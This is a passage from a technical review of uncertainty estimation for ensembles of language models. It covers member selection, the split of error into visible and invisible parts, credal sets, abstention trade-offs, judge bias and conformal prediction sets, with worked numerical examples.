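For example, suppose the first model is right 80% of the time. An exact copy would add zero bits. A model that is right only 70% of the time but errs independently would add 0.077 bits, so the rule selects it over the copy. The second model never changes the group's answer here, since the best policy is still to follow the first one. But it improves the estimate of uncertainty, because the first model's answer has a 90% chance of being right when the two agree and a 63% chance when they differ.

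The information that a group carries about Y suits this purpose because it equals the reduction in expected loss, in bits, from the best possible use of its members' answers. Turkmen and colleagues prove that choosing the most accurate models is optimal if all errors are independent, but this may not hold when errors are correlated.

They also derive a limit on what any number of models can achieve. In their model of correlated errors, each answer depends on a hidden score with a normal distribution, and the scores of any two models have a correlation of ρ. If every model has accuracy α, the error rate of the best possible combination approaches

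Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For an accuracy of 80% and ρ = 0.55, the average correlation they estimated for medical questions, the error rate never falls below about 13%. Since ρ is a correlation between hidden scores and not between the errors themselves, it should not go into the formula for the effective number.

To obtain true/false questions, Turkmen and colleagues paired each multiple-choice question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. They used 80% of the results to choose models and to learn which answer was more often right for each pattern of responses, then tested on the rest. These are the error rates:

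| Questions | Candidate models | Models chosen | Greedy selection | Most accurate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 12 | 5 | 16.3% | 17.0% |
| MMLU | 13 | 6 | 14.1% | 14.9% |

The gains are small but similar on both sets. The best single models had error rates of about 17% and 15%, and choosing the group by accuracy alone barely improved on them. On MedMCQA, the greedy method chose models from four developers, all with an accuracy of at least 73%. A rule that penalised similarity more heavily chose a model with 67% accuracy by its third pick, and the group's error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

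Larger groups did worse. With all 13 models, the error rate on MMLU rose to 17.1%, because 13 true/false answers can form 8,192 patterns and there were only 8,000 labelled examples to learn them from. On film reviews, where the average correlation was 0.90, selection made little difference. Turkmen and colleagues measured only whether the group's answer was right, so the quality of its uncertainty needs a separate test.

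### Choosing members for each question

Greedy selection fixes one group for all questions. Kruse, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, propose a method called MUSE that chooses a subset of predictions separately for every yes/no question, without using the right answers. They ran each of four open models ten times per question and repeatedly resampled the outputs to get several estimates of the probability of "yes". MUSE then works as follows:

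1. Sort the predictions by confidence, which is the distance between the probability of "yes" and 0.5.
2. Start the subset with the most confident prediction.
3. Consider the next prediction in the list. Calculate the disagreement within the enlarged subset, as the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between each prediction and the subset's mean.
4. In the greedy version, stop before adding a prediction if the subset would have reached a minimum size and the addition would raise the disagreement by more than a set tolerance. Otherwise add it and go on to the next.
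5. Average the chosen predictions, either equally or with more weight for those with low entropy.

The conservative version adds the average entropy of the predictions, multiplied by a constant, to the disagreement. Once the subset has reached the minimum size, this version accepts another prediction only if adding it lowers the sum by at least a set amount.

Kruse and colleagues tested MUSE on hospital records, among other data. AUROC here measures how well the probability of "yes" separates the patients for whom "yes" was true from the others:

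| Prediction | Best single model | Average of all models | MUSE, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of three days or more | 0.578 | 0.539 | 0.615 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.591 | 0.584 | 0.605 |
| Death in hospital | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.596 |

MUSE had a higher AUROC than the plain average on all three tasks, but the difference was negligible for deaths, where one model alone did much better. The plain average had a lower calibration error on all three tasks, although Kruse and colleagues claim that MUSE is better calibrated. For stays of seven days or more, the plain average had a calibration error of 3.3%, compared with 35.0% for greedy MUSE.

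MUSE fails when weak models dominate. When predicting abnormal blood fats, greedy MUSE had an AUROC of 0.332, well below chance, while the best single model reached 0.525. On TruthfulQA, greedy MUSE with all four models reached 0.576, compared with 0.729 for the strongest model alone. Using the conservative version with only two models raised this to 0.723, but choosing those two required knowing how well each model performed.

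Starting with the most confident prediction also favours overconfident models. The main experiments required at least twenty predictions in each subset but used only four models, so many of the predictions must have been repeated estimates from the same model, which are near-copies of each other.

### Agreement that comes from the selection

A group of models chosen because they agree will show low disagreement whether or not they are right. In the running example, if the software keeps only models 1 and 2, the between-model part falls from 0.46 to 0.01 bits and the group answers A. If it instead starts with the most confident model and rejects those that disagree with it, only model 3 remains, which gives the answer B and a between-model part of zero. Both results look like a consensus, but disagreement fell only because the software removed models.

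MUSE is vulnerable to this problem because it measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement within the chosen subset. Selecting a subset may still improve the averaged probability, and a test against known answers can show whether it does. But low disagreement within the subset is not evidence for the answer. It is better to calculate disagreement over all the original models, including those left out of the average.

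Choosing questions on which models agree is risky too. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) examined ratings of classroom teaching and kept only the cases where three models agreed. It warns that such agreement may amplify a flawed rule of thumb that all three use.

As with performance weights, the labelled questions used to choose the members should not be reused to measure the group's disagreement and errors.

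### Errors that no member disputes

Discussion among the models doesn't remove the errors they share. Fortuna and Bertalanič let models read each other's estimates and revise their own. The spread within groups fell by 93%, but the error that the answers to a question had in common stayed almost the same. After such a discussion, the models nearly agree but are hardly more accurate than before, so disagreement should be measured on the answers they gave independently.

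Questions with known answers can expose shared errors even when no model disagrees. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) also points out that labelled data test the predictions on which models agree. The sample of labelled questions must therefore include some that the models answer unanimously, since people are otherwise least likely to check those answers. If a random sample of 100 unanimous answers contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%. If about 9% of all unanimous answers are wrong, as in Kohli's study, a sample of that size will usually contain several errors.

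Another language model is a poor substitute for these known answers. Kim and colleagues graded models against other models' answers and found that less accurate models received scores that were too high. When the grader and the graded model made the same mistake, the grader counted it as correct.

A labelled sample shows how often a group of models errs, but not which of its new answers are wrong. It can be used to correct errors that follow a pattern, such as a general tendency to overestimate. When Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted such a correction on labelled questions, it removed the overall bias but not the errors specific to each question.

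For a single new question, the group needs evidence from outside the models. Some of the hardest questions about Colombian law were about a resolution that the models had not been given, or a court ruling issued after their training. Supplying the document could correct all the models at once. But retrieval can also create a shared error if every model reads the same outdated page. Models may also misread good evidence in the same way. The fact-checking study suggests this, because its Gemma and Qwen models made similar errors while working from the same fixed evidence.

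For calculations and code, running a program gives a result that does not depend on what the models learned in training. If five models agree that a function returns 12 but it returns 13, running it once exposes the error. The check is weaker when the models must first turn a question into a calculation, because they may all use the same wrong formula, which the program will evaluate correctly.

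## How much epistemic uncertainty disagreement can capture

Papers and software libraries often label the between-model part "epistemic uncertainty". The label is exactly right under certain assumptions, but it is wrong when all members share an error, because the between-model part can then be zero while every member's excess loss is large. An identity shows what disagreement misses when the assumptions fail.

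### When the label is correct

The between-model part is the linear pool's expected excess loss when a randomly chosen member has the true distribution. It therefore equals the pool's epistemic uncertainty if one member has the true distribution and each member's weight is the probability that it is the one.

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior weights each model by its probability given the data. An ensemble approximates these weights if its members are draws from the posterior and the posterior gives weight to the true process. If the true process lies outside the family of models, the draws can agree closely on a wrong prediction.

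Models from different developers meet neither condition. Nobody drew them from a distribution, so giving a model a weight of one third doesn't mean it has a one-in-three chance of being right. When a question has a settled answer, the true distribution gives that answer a probability of 1. No model in the running example gives any answer a probability of 1, so none has the true distribution.

If the average prediction equals the truth, as Hamidieh and colleagues assume, the correct measure is instead the reverse mutual information, which is 0.96 bits in the running example. The pool then has no excess loss, and the reverse mutual information equals the members' average excess loss.

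### The visible and invisible parts of the error

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues derive a split that doesn't require any member to be right. If p is the true distribution, the members' average excess loss is Σ w_m KL(p‖p_m). Subtracting the pool's excess loss and adding it back gives

Σ w_m KL(p‖p_m) = [Σ w_m KL(p‖p_m) − KL(p‖p_pool)] + KL(p‖p_pool).

The bracketed expression is the loss that pooling removes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call it the visible part of the epistemic uncertainty, because the ensemble gives access to it. The last term, the pool's excess loss, is the invisible part. The identity holds for both the linear and the logarithmic pool, and neither part can be negative.

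Take a question with two possible outcomes and two members that both favour the wrong one:

| | First outcome | Second outcome | Excess loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Member 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.65 |
| Member 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.79 |
| Linear pool | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.15 |

The members' average excess loss is 1.22 bits. Pooling removes 0.08 bits, so disagreement captures only 6% of the excess loss. The other 94% remains because both members err in the same direction, and the average of their probabilities for the first outcome can't exceed 0.4.

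The between-model part, 0.03 bits, is how much pooling raises entropy above the members' average. It differs from both the invisible part and the visible part, which is how much pooling lowers loss below the members' average. It also does not depend on the true probabilities. If these were 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the members' average excess loss would drop from 1.22 to 0.19 bits, but the between-model part would still be 0.03 bits.

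The running example shows how much depends on the truth. Its between-model part is 0.46 bits in every row:

| What is true | Members' average excess loss | Visible | Invisible | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three members, each equally likely | 1.42 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 68% |
| The linear pool | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 | 100% |
| A is the right answer | 2.49 | 1.50 | 0.99 | 60% |
| B is the right answer | 1.74 | 0.47 | 1.27 | 27% |
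| C is the right answer | 3.66 | 0.07 | 3.58 | 2% |

In the first row, the between-model part equals the *invisible* part. The name "invisible" is therefore slightly misleading when the Bayesian conditions hold, because the expected value of this part can then be calculated from the members' distributions alone. When the conditions fail, calculating it requires knowing the truth.

With the logarithmic pool, the spread is the part of the total excess loss that we can calculate without knowing the truth. It is 0.04 bits for the two members above and 0.85 bits for the running example. Because the total is unknown, we can't tell whether the spread is most of the error or a small part of it.

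### How the visible share changes with model size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured both parts for next-token predictions on 96 passages of recent web text, using the logarithmic pool. Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi are families of open models with several training runs at each size, and these runs differ in their random seeds. DataDecide includes one series trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and one trained on Dolma, which also contains books and code.

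Both parts shrank with size roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in parameters cut them by a fixed percentage. The invisible part shrank faster in every family:

| Family | Fall in disagreement per tenfold size | Fall in invisible part per tenfold size | Visible share, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 37% | 48% | 8.1% (14 million parameters) to 11.7% (405 million) |
| DataDecide, C4 | 31% | 43% | 5.3% (7 million) to 11.8% (1.3 billion) |
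| DataDecide, Dolma | 30% | 45% | 9.5% (191 million) to 11.6% (1.3 billion) |
| Delphi | 37% | 53% | 9.3% (447 million) to 14.4% (9.7 billion) |

A separate pair of Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters had a visible share of 15.1%. The rate at which disagreement falls for Pythia depends on which models the fit includes. Fitting only the three sizes above 60 million parameters gives the 37% fall and an exponent of 0.200. Including the two smaller sizes reduces the fall to 27% and the exponent to 0.138.

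Calculating the shares requires the true entropy of the text, which nobody knows. For the last column, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used 0.48 bits per byte, the lowest loss of any model they tested. Apart from sampling error, the true entropy can't be higher than that, and a lower value would make every share smaller. With 0.38 bits per byte, the lowest value they consider plausible, the share for the largest Delphi models is 8.7% instead of 14.4%.

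These shares also include a correction that estimates the disagreement among infinitely many similar models. Pooling the three Delphi models actually removed 9.6% of the excess loss, rather than the corrected 14.4%.

Whether the visible share grows with model size also depends on the assumed entropy. The share would shrink with size if the true entropy were below about 0.2 to 0.3 bits per byte, depending on the family, but such values are well outside the plausible range. Extrapolating the fitted curves to a trillion parameters, far beyond the data, gives visible shares of 17% to 33% for the public families, so most of the error would still be invisible.

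Disagreement can help locate a model's errors even when it captures only a small share of epistemic uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the excess loss at individual positions in a text by using a stronger model's distribution as a stand-in for the truth. At the largest sizes in four public model families, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in this estimate, compared with 10% to 27% for a single model's entropy. For their own much smaller models, which read text byte by byte, entropy did better at every size. The stronger model may also share errors with the models being compared. For the Qwen groups it was Qwen2.5 72B, so the estimate left out any mistake common to the Qwen models.

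It is unclear how far these shares apply to a mixed group that answers questions. None of the 72 groups in the study combined models from different developers. Next-token prediction also involves choices of wording, which a common set of candidate answers removes. A mixed group may have a higher visible share if its members' errors are less alike. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that when members differ in skill, a group can improve on their average loss without improving on the best member. A high visible share may then only reflect one very bad member.

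### Members that share training

Fine-tuned versions of one base model are a cheap way to build a group, but they have most of their training in common. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured what this costs with their byte-level models, which have up to 170 million parameters. They started pairs from the same partly trained model and gave each member the remaining data in a different order. Compared with the disagreement between fully separate runs, the share lost was roughly

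0.86 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445.

Sharing the first half of training therefore removes about 63% of the disagreement. Extrapolating to 90% shared training gives a loss of 82%.

LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Pairs of models trained this way disagreed a quarter to half as much as pairs that started from the same point but updated all their weights. The LoRA pools also had a higher loss than a single model that had continued full training, so their closer agreement did not mean that they had less epistemic uncertainty.

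Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also rewarded disagreement during training, which made the visible part 2.3 to 2.7 times as large. But the members' average loss also rose, by an amount equal to 93% to 106% of the added disagreement, so pooling mostly removed errors that the reward had introduced.

### Conflict and ignorance

According to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, mutual information, and with it the between-model part, measures conflict more than ignorance. The argument uses a yes/no question for which the true chance of "yes" is unknown. In bits:

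| Belief about the chance of "yes" | Total | Within models | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any value from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The belief in the first row looks like complete ignorance. The belief in the second row has higher "epistemic" uncertainty, even though it excludes every value between 0 and 1, which is substantial knowledge.

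The numbers make sense if epistemic uncertainty means excess loss. Someone who predicts 50% when the true chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 loses 0.28 bits more, on average, than someone who knows the chance. If the true chance is either 0 or 1, the same prediction loses 1 bit more. The between-model part measures the expected excess loss from not knowing which model is right, so the objection applies only to people who read it as the amount of ignorance. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* defends mutual information on similar grounds, as the expected gain from learning the model's parameters, and notes that researchers use it successfully to decide which data to collect.

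A more damaging objection is that the within-model part, the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty, can include epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge could remove. In the first row of the table, the true aleatoric uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, and 0.72 is only an average over the possibilities. The same paper trained image classifiers on growing fractions of their data. More training data can't change how ambiguous the test images are, so a measure of aleatoric uncertainty should not fall. The within-model part fell in three of four experiments, so it must have included some epistemic uncertainty, as it does when language models are all uncertain about a question with a settled answer.

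### Disagreement that comes from training settings

Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* gives a case where this definition contradicts the mutual-information measure. All the training examples come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, but the model must predict a label in another region, where a hidden fact determines it. The mutual information stays at 1 bit no matter how many examples the model sees from the first region, but a single observation from the second reduces it to zero. Similarly, more web text will not teach a model the terms of an unpublished contract, but reading the contract will. A high epistemic score is therefore a reason to look for different data, not necessarily more of the same kind.

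The paper also proves that an ensemble's disagreement can be far too low or far too high. In the low case, a hidden fact makes "yes" either 10% or 90% likely, and the input doesn't show which. The best single prediction is 50%, so well-trained networks converge on it. An ensemble that represented the uncertainty correctly would have half its members at 10% and half at 90%, and a between-model part of 0.53 bits. In an experiment with eight small networks, this part fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. Calibration tests can't detect the problem, because a prediction of 50% is perfectly calibrated here.

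Disagreement can be too high when many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, because the random starting weights then determine which of these solutions training reaches. For linear models, the variance of the ensemble members' predictions is proportional to the square of the scale of the starting weights, so doubling that scale quadruples the variance with the same data. Ensembles of 256 models matched this formula with a median error of 1.9%. Their variance was correct only when the scale matched the spread of plausible true weights.

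These are toy problems chosen to represent two extremes, and the paper places practical ensembles somewhere between them. The results prove that disagreement can depend on training settings alone, but they don't prove that it mostly does in language models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues have some evidence that it does not. With the same training settings, the same ensembles could disagree several times as much on specialised material, such as chess games and chemical formulas, as on ordinary web text.

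In a mixed group, the settings also differ between models. Post-training that makes a model more confident can by itself increase the between-model part of the uncertainty, as in the running example, where all of each model's probability shifted to its most probable answer.

### Collapse in large models

When each member is itself an average of several models, the disagreement between members can be much smaller than the disagreement among the underlying models. Suppose half of all training runs produce a model certain of X and the other half a model certain of Y. Two such models disagree by 0.5 bits on average, because half of all pairs agree completely and the other half disagree by 1 bit. If each member is instead the average of 100 such models, nearly every member is close to an even split between X and Y. Two members then disagree by only about 0.004 bits on average, although the 200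 underlying models are as divided as before.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* shows this effect with 24 image classifiers divided into sub-ensembles. As the sub-ensembles grew, the disagreement between them shrank and gradually became less useful for separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The paper suggests that a single wide network may also act as a hidden ensemble, because its layers average over many internal units. If so, large models would produce similar predictions even when the parts within each model still disagree.

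In small networks that classify handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the networks became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. However, disagreement became slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images, so lower disagreement doesn't have to mean a weaker signal. The paper presents the hidden ensemble as a hypothesis and allows for other explanations. It also reports recovering some of the lost disagreement by splitting large vision models into sub-models, a method that requires access to the models' weights.

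The word "collapse" only partly fits the results on language models. Disagreement also falls with model size there, but total error falls faster, so disagreement becomes a larger share of the remaining error. The same threshold is therefore unsuitable for comparing groups of small models with groups of large ones, because a between-model part that is low for small models may be high for large ones.

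### The statistical defence of deep ensembles

Jain and Bates give the best theoretical reason to trust the disagreement among copies of one network. They first show what mutual information becomes when there is a lot of data and the model family contains the truth. For a yes/no question it is approximately, in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits),

variance of the predicted probability / (2p(1 − p)),

where p is the true probability of "yes". The variance shrinks in proportion to the number of training examples, so disagreement fades as data accumulate, as epistemic uncertainty should.

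*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* also objects that mutual information is lower when the chance of "yes" is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 than when the range is 0.45 to 0.85, although both ranges have the same width. The paper gives the two values as 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but an exact calculation gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the difference is small. The difference is also reasonable, because the same error in a probability matters more when the outcome is nearly certain. In Jain and Bates's formula, a given variance counts about five times as much at p = 0.95 as at p = 0.5.

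Next, they replace the posterior with models refitted to randomly reweighted training data, which developers can compute. They prove that the disagreement among these models approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the data grow. This disagreement is exactly the sum of a part due to reweighting the data and a part due to the random seed. The seed part, which was larger in their experiments, is nearly the same as what a deep ensemble measures.

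The theorem assumes that training finds the single best-fitting set of parameters, in which case the seed would make no difference. If the seed accounts for most of the variation in real networks, the theorem doesn't apply to them. The experiments are still a practical reason to use deep ensembles, but the proof doesn't establish that variation between seeds has the right size.

The defence doesn't extend to a mixed group, because its members are not refits of one model to reweighted versions of a common dataset.

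### Keeping a set of distributions instead of an average

A single distribution can't distinguish knowing that a coin is fair from knowing nothing about it, since heads gets a probability of 0.5 in both cases. Some researchers therefore represent epistemic uncertainty by a set of plausible distributions, called a credal set. If the coin is known to be fair, the set contains only the distribution that gives heads a probability of 0.5. If nothing is known about the coin, the set contains every distribution, with probabilities of heads from 0 to 1.

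A simple way to build such a set from a group is to include the members' distributions and all their weighted averages. The lower probability of an event is then the lowest that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. For the running example:

| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.503 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.413 |
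| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.083 |
| A or B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.917 |

No member holds the moderate opinion that the pool's 0.503 for A suggests. The interval from 0.01 to 0.80 shows the conflict directly. The last row shows that the group is nearly unanimous that the answer is A or B. This interval has to be computed from each member's total probability for A and B, because adding the lower probabilities of A and B would give only 0.16.

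The set can also rule out answers. All three models give B a higher probability than C, so C can't be the most probable answer under any distribution in the set. A and B both remain, because model 3 gives B the highest probability and the other two give A the highest. Software could then return both answers or ask a person to decide.

The entropy also becomes an interval. It ranges from 0.55 bits, for model 3's distribution, to 1.37 bits, for a mixture of models 2 and 3 that gives A and B a probability of 0.45 each. The linear pool's entropy, 1.32 bits, is close to the top of this range.

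Unlike the linear pool, a credal set doesn't depend on the members' weights. Adding an exact copy of model 3 changes the pool's answer from A to B but leaves every interval in the table unchanged. But one incompetent member can make the intervals very wide, and adding members can never narrow them. A user who has to act on a single probability needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst distribution in the set. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* mentions sets as an alternative to averaging, but cautions that they don't necessarily make aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty easier to separate.

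They also don't reveal errors that the members share. In the earlier example with two members, the interval for the first outcome runs from 0.2 to 0.4, but the outcome's true probability is 0.9.

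## Testing the group's uncertainty and acting on it

Running several models takes more computation than running one, so a group's uncertainty score is worth computing only if, on questions with known answers, it outperforms scores that take less computation. A tester can check how well the score ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than correct ones, how accurate its probabilities are, and how many errors the software avoids by declining to answer when uncertainty is high. A score can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

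### Ranking errors and stating probabilities

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it works for entropy and disagreement, which are not probabilities of being wrong. The pooled probability of the group's answer can also be tested more strictly, by checking whether it matches how often the answer is right.

Log loss and the Brier score both measure how well the stated probabilities match the outcomes, and on average they are lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. Here the Brier score uses only the probability of the group's answer, which it compares with 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To compute the expected calibration error, software first sorts the answers into bins by confidence.

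Suppose that a group is right on 70 of 100 questions. One score gives its answer 99% whenever the answer is right and 95% whenever it is wrong. Another gives 70% every time. With ten equal bins, the results are:

| Stated probability | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% if right, 95% if wrong | 1.00 | 27.8% | 0.271 | 1.31 bits |
| Always 70% | 0.50 | 0% | 0.210 | 0.88 bits |

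The first score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but its probabilities are less accurate than the second's. Recalibrating it on held-out questions can correct this by lowering 95% to nearly zero. Recalibration can't make the second score separate right answers from wrong ones, because it gives both the same number.

Kruse and colleagues report that their strongest model had an AUROC of 0.729 on TruthfulQA but a calibration error of 57.3%. They report nearly the reverse for a majority vote on hospital stays of three days or more, with an AUROC of 0.540 and a calibration error of 2.4%. However, the vote's Brier score of 0.386 does not fit such a small calibration error, because always stating 50% gives a score of 0.25 and only miscalibration can raise it far above that.

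Ou and colleagues tested ranking, calibration and coverage separately and found that the results depended on the type of task and on whether the models reasoned before answering. A good result on trivia questions is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on programming tasks.

### Declining the most uncertain questions

Suppose that a group answers 100 questions and makes 30 errors. The software then declines the 20 questions with the highest uncertainty, which include 14 of the errors. That leaves 16 errors in 80 answers, or 20%. Two reference points help to judge this result:

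| Questions declined | Errors among them | Errors left | Error rate on the other 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at random, on average | 6 | 24 | 30% |
| The 20 most uncertain | 14 | 16 | 20% |
| 20 errors, with perfect ranking | 20 | 10 | 12.5% |

Declining questions by this score lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points, compared with 17.5 for a perfect ranking. It also withholds six right answers from the user. Repeating the calculation for every possible number of declined questions gives a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate against the share of questions answered.

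Whether declining is worthwhile depends on how bad an error is compared with a refusal. Here the software avoids 14 errors by declining 20 questions, so declining helps if an error is more than 20/14, or about 1.4, times as bad as a refusal. With a well-calibrated probability of error, the software can decide question by question. If an error is ten times as bad as a refusal, it should decline whenever that probability exceeds 10%. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) studies this trade-off for language models that have to weigh their confidence against explicit penalties.

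A hundred questions are too few to choose between similar scores. For example, an error rate of 20% on 80 answers has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. Repeatedly resampling the questions and recalculating both scores each time shows whether one is reliably better.

### Fair comparisons

A group's rival should be a single model with the same total number of samples, as in the tests by Hamidieh and colleagues. Equal samples do not always mean equal cost, since prices differ between models and cross-scoring adds computation, so a tester should report the cost as well. At least three baselines are necessary:

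| Baseline | Conclusion if the group's score does no better |
|---|---|
| Best single member with the same number of samples | The other members add nothing useful on this task |
| Within-model part alone | Disagreement adds nothing to the members' own doubt |
| Plain vote | The members' probabilities are not worth collecting |

The tester should pick the best single member on separate questions. Picking it on the test questions favours whichever model was lucky there.

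AUROC can mislead when the group and its best member give different answers, because each score is then tested on a different set of errors. Suppose the best member makes only 20 errors on the same 100 questions, and declining its 20 most uncertain answers removes eight of them. That leaves 12 errors in 80 answers, or 15%, compared with the group's 20%. The group's score identifies a larger share of the group's errors, but the user is better off with the best member. Comparing error rates at the same share of questions answered accounts for both how accurate the answers are and how well the scores identify errors.

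### Right answers that nobody proposed

For open-ended questions, the tester should report how often the right answer was in the common candidate set. Suppose it was missing for 12 of the group's 30 errors. Only more samples, new members or retrieved documents can help with those 12. In the other 18 cases, the right answer was in the set but another answer ranked higher, so better weights or recalibration might help.

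A single accuracy figure of 70% does not show this difference. Choosing the right answer every time it appears among the existing candidates would give 88% accuracy. When the list is a union of every member's samples, as in the work of Vashurin and colleagues, the tester can also count how often only one member supplied the right answer.

### Mistakes by the grader

A person or a program has to mark the answers as right or wrong. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) lists how earlier papers on uncertainty did this. Many used another language model as the judge, while others counted overlapping words or relied on people.

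A judge's mistakes bias the reported accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) measures them by having people label some of the same answers. This gives the judge's sensitivity, the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. With a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 80% and a true accuracy of 70%, the judge reports 0.95 × 70% + 0.20 × 30% = 72.5%. Solving for the true accuracy gives a correction:

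true accuracy = (reported accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The effect of the judge's mistakes on AUROC depends on whether they are related to the uncertainty score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) describes AUROC as noisy but unbiased when the mistakes are unrelated to the score. Such mistakes preserve the order of the methods on average, but they move the AUROC values towards 0.5. With the judge above, a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as about 0.74.

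The ranking of uncertainty methods can change when an uncertainty score and the grader make related mistakes. The same paper found that some uncertainty scores and some automatic graders both depend on the length of the answer, which gives those scores an artificial advantage. It recommends language models as judges because they agreed best with people in a human check of 450 samples. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that someone who picks the grader to suit a method can often improve that method's rank.

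A judge that shares the members' errors is the most worrying case for a group of models. Suppose the members agree on 50 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and disagree by the same amount on each of another 20 right and 20 wrong ones. Disagreement cannot detect the 10 wrong answers that the members agree on, and its AUROC is 0.69. If the judge shares those 10 errors, it marks the answers as right, and the measured AUROC rises to 0.875.

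Giving the judge a reference answer reduces this risk, and multiple-choice questions avoid it. For open-ended questions, people should check a sample of the judge's decisions, including some about unanimous answers.

### Sets of answers with a stated coverage rate

A threshold on uncertainty leads to either an answer or a refusal. Conformal prediction instead returns a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, called the coverage. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) sets out the common "split" version. With n calibration questions and a target error rate of α, it has three steps:

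1. Score the right answer to each calibration question. For a group, the score can be one minus the answer's pooled probability.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff. For 99 questions and a 10% target, this is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new question, return every candidate with a score no higher than the cutoff.

In the running example, A, B and C score 0.497, 0.587 and 0.917. If the cutoff is 0.65, the software returns A and B. This is the same as keeping every answer with a pooled probability of at least 0.35.

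The right answer to the new question also has a score, which makes 100 scores. Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is at or below the cutoff with a probability of at least 90%. This holds even if the models are not calibrated. Poor probabilities make the sets larger, but they don't reduce the coverage.

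The 90% coverage rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration questions, the true coverage of any one cutoff typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. The rate is also an average over new questions, so coverage can be 98% on easy questions and 70% on hard ones.

Prediction sets can reach their target coverage while ruling out few options. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two models individually, and coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. But at 90% coverage, the sets from one model, Jais, held 86% of the options in English and 89% in Arabic. Sets chosen at random would need 90% of the options to reach the same coverage. One-option sets from the other model, Qwen, were right 86.7% of the time in English and 78.1% in Arabic, so a one-option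 set can't be assumed to have a 90% chance of being right.

### Coverage when the right answer is missing

The software cannot return an answer that isn't on its list. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) notes that some calibration questions may have no acceptable answer among those sampled. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives such questions an infinite score. With 99 calibration questions, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score, which is finite if no more than nine scores are infinite. If ten or more are infinite, so is the cutoff, and the software returns the whole list every time, even though the list may not contain the right answer.

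When the calibration leaves out questions whose right answer is not on the list, the coverage guarantee is weaker and applies only to the remaining questions. If those are 85% of all questions, a 90% target guarantees only 76.5% coverage overall, and no cutoff can raise overall coverage above 85%.

In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) trains a classifier to predict from the question alone whether a model's samples will include the right answer. Calibration uses only the questions the classifier accepts. If ρ is the share of accepted questions whose samples lack the right answer, coverage on accepted questions lies between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ, or between 84% and 94% for α = 0.10 and ρ = 0.06. In tests on single models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, average coverage was 74% on accepted questions and 65% overall. The method therefore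 finds questions on which the sets are more reliable, but it doesn't supply the missing answers.

### Conformal prediction with several models

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a linear pool of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. Each model assigned a percentage to every option, then received a summary of the others' responses and revised its percentages, for four rounds in all. The software acts on a set with one answer, passes a set with several to a person, and requests a full review if the set is empty.

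Coverage was between 93.0% and 97.6% on eight MMLU-Pro subjects and two other datasets, against a target of 95%. After the last round, the answer sets contained an average of 1.01 of the ten options in mathematics and 6.91 in law.

Discussion often produced false agreement. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 MMLU-Pro test questions, and on 469 of these they ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. Including the cases where they agreed from the start, they were unanimously wrong on 586 questions at the end. Wang and colleagues compared how many of these each rule would refer to a person:

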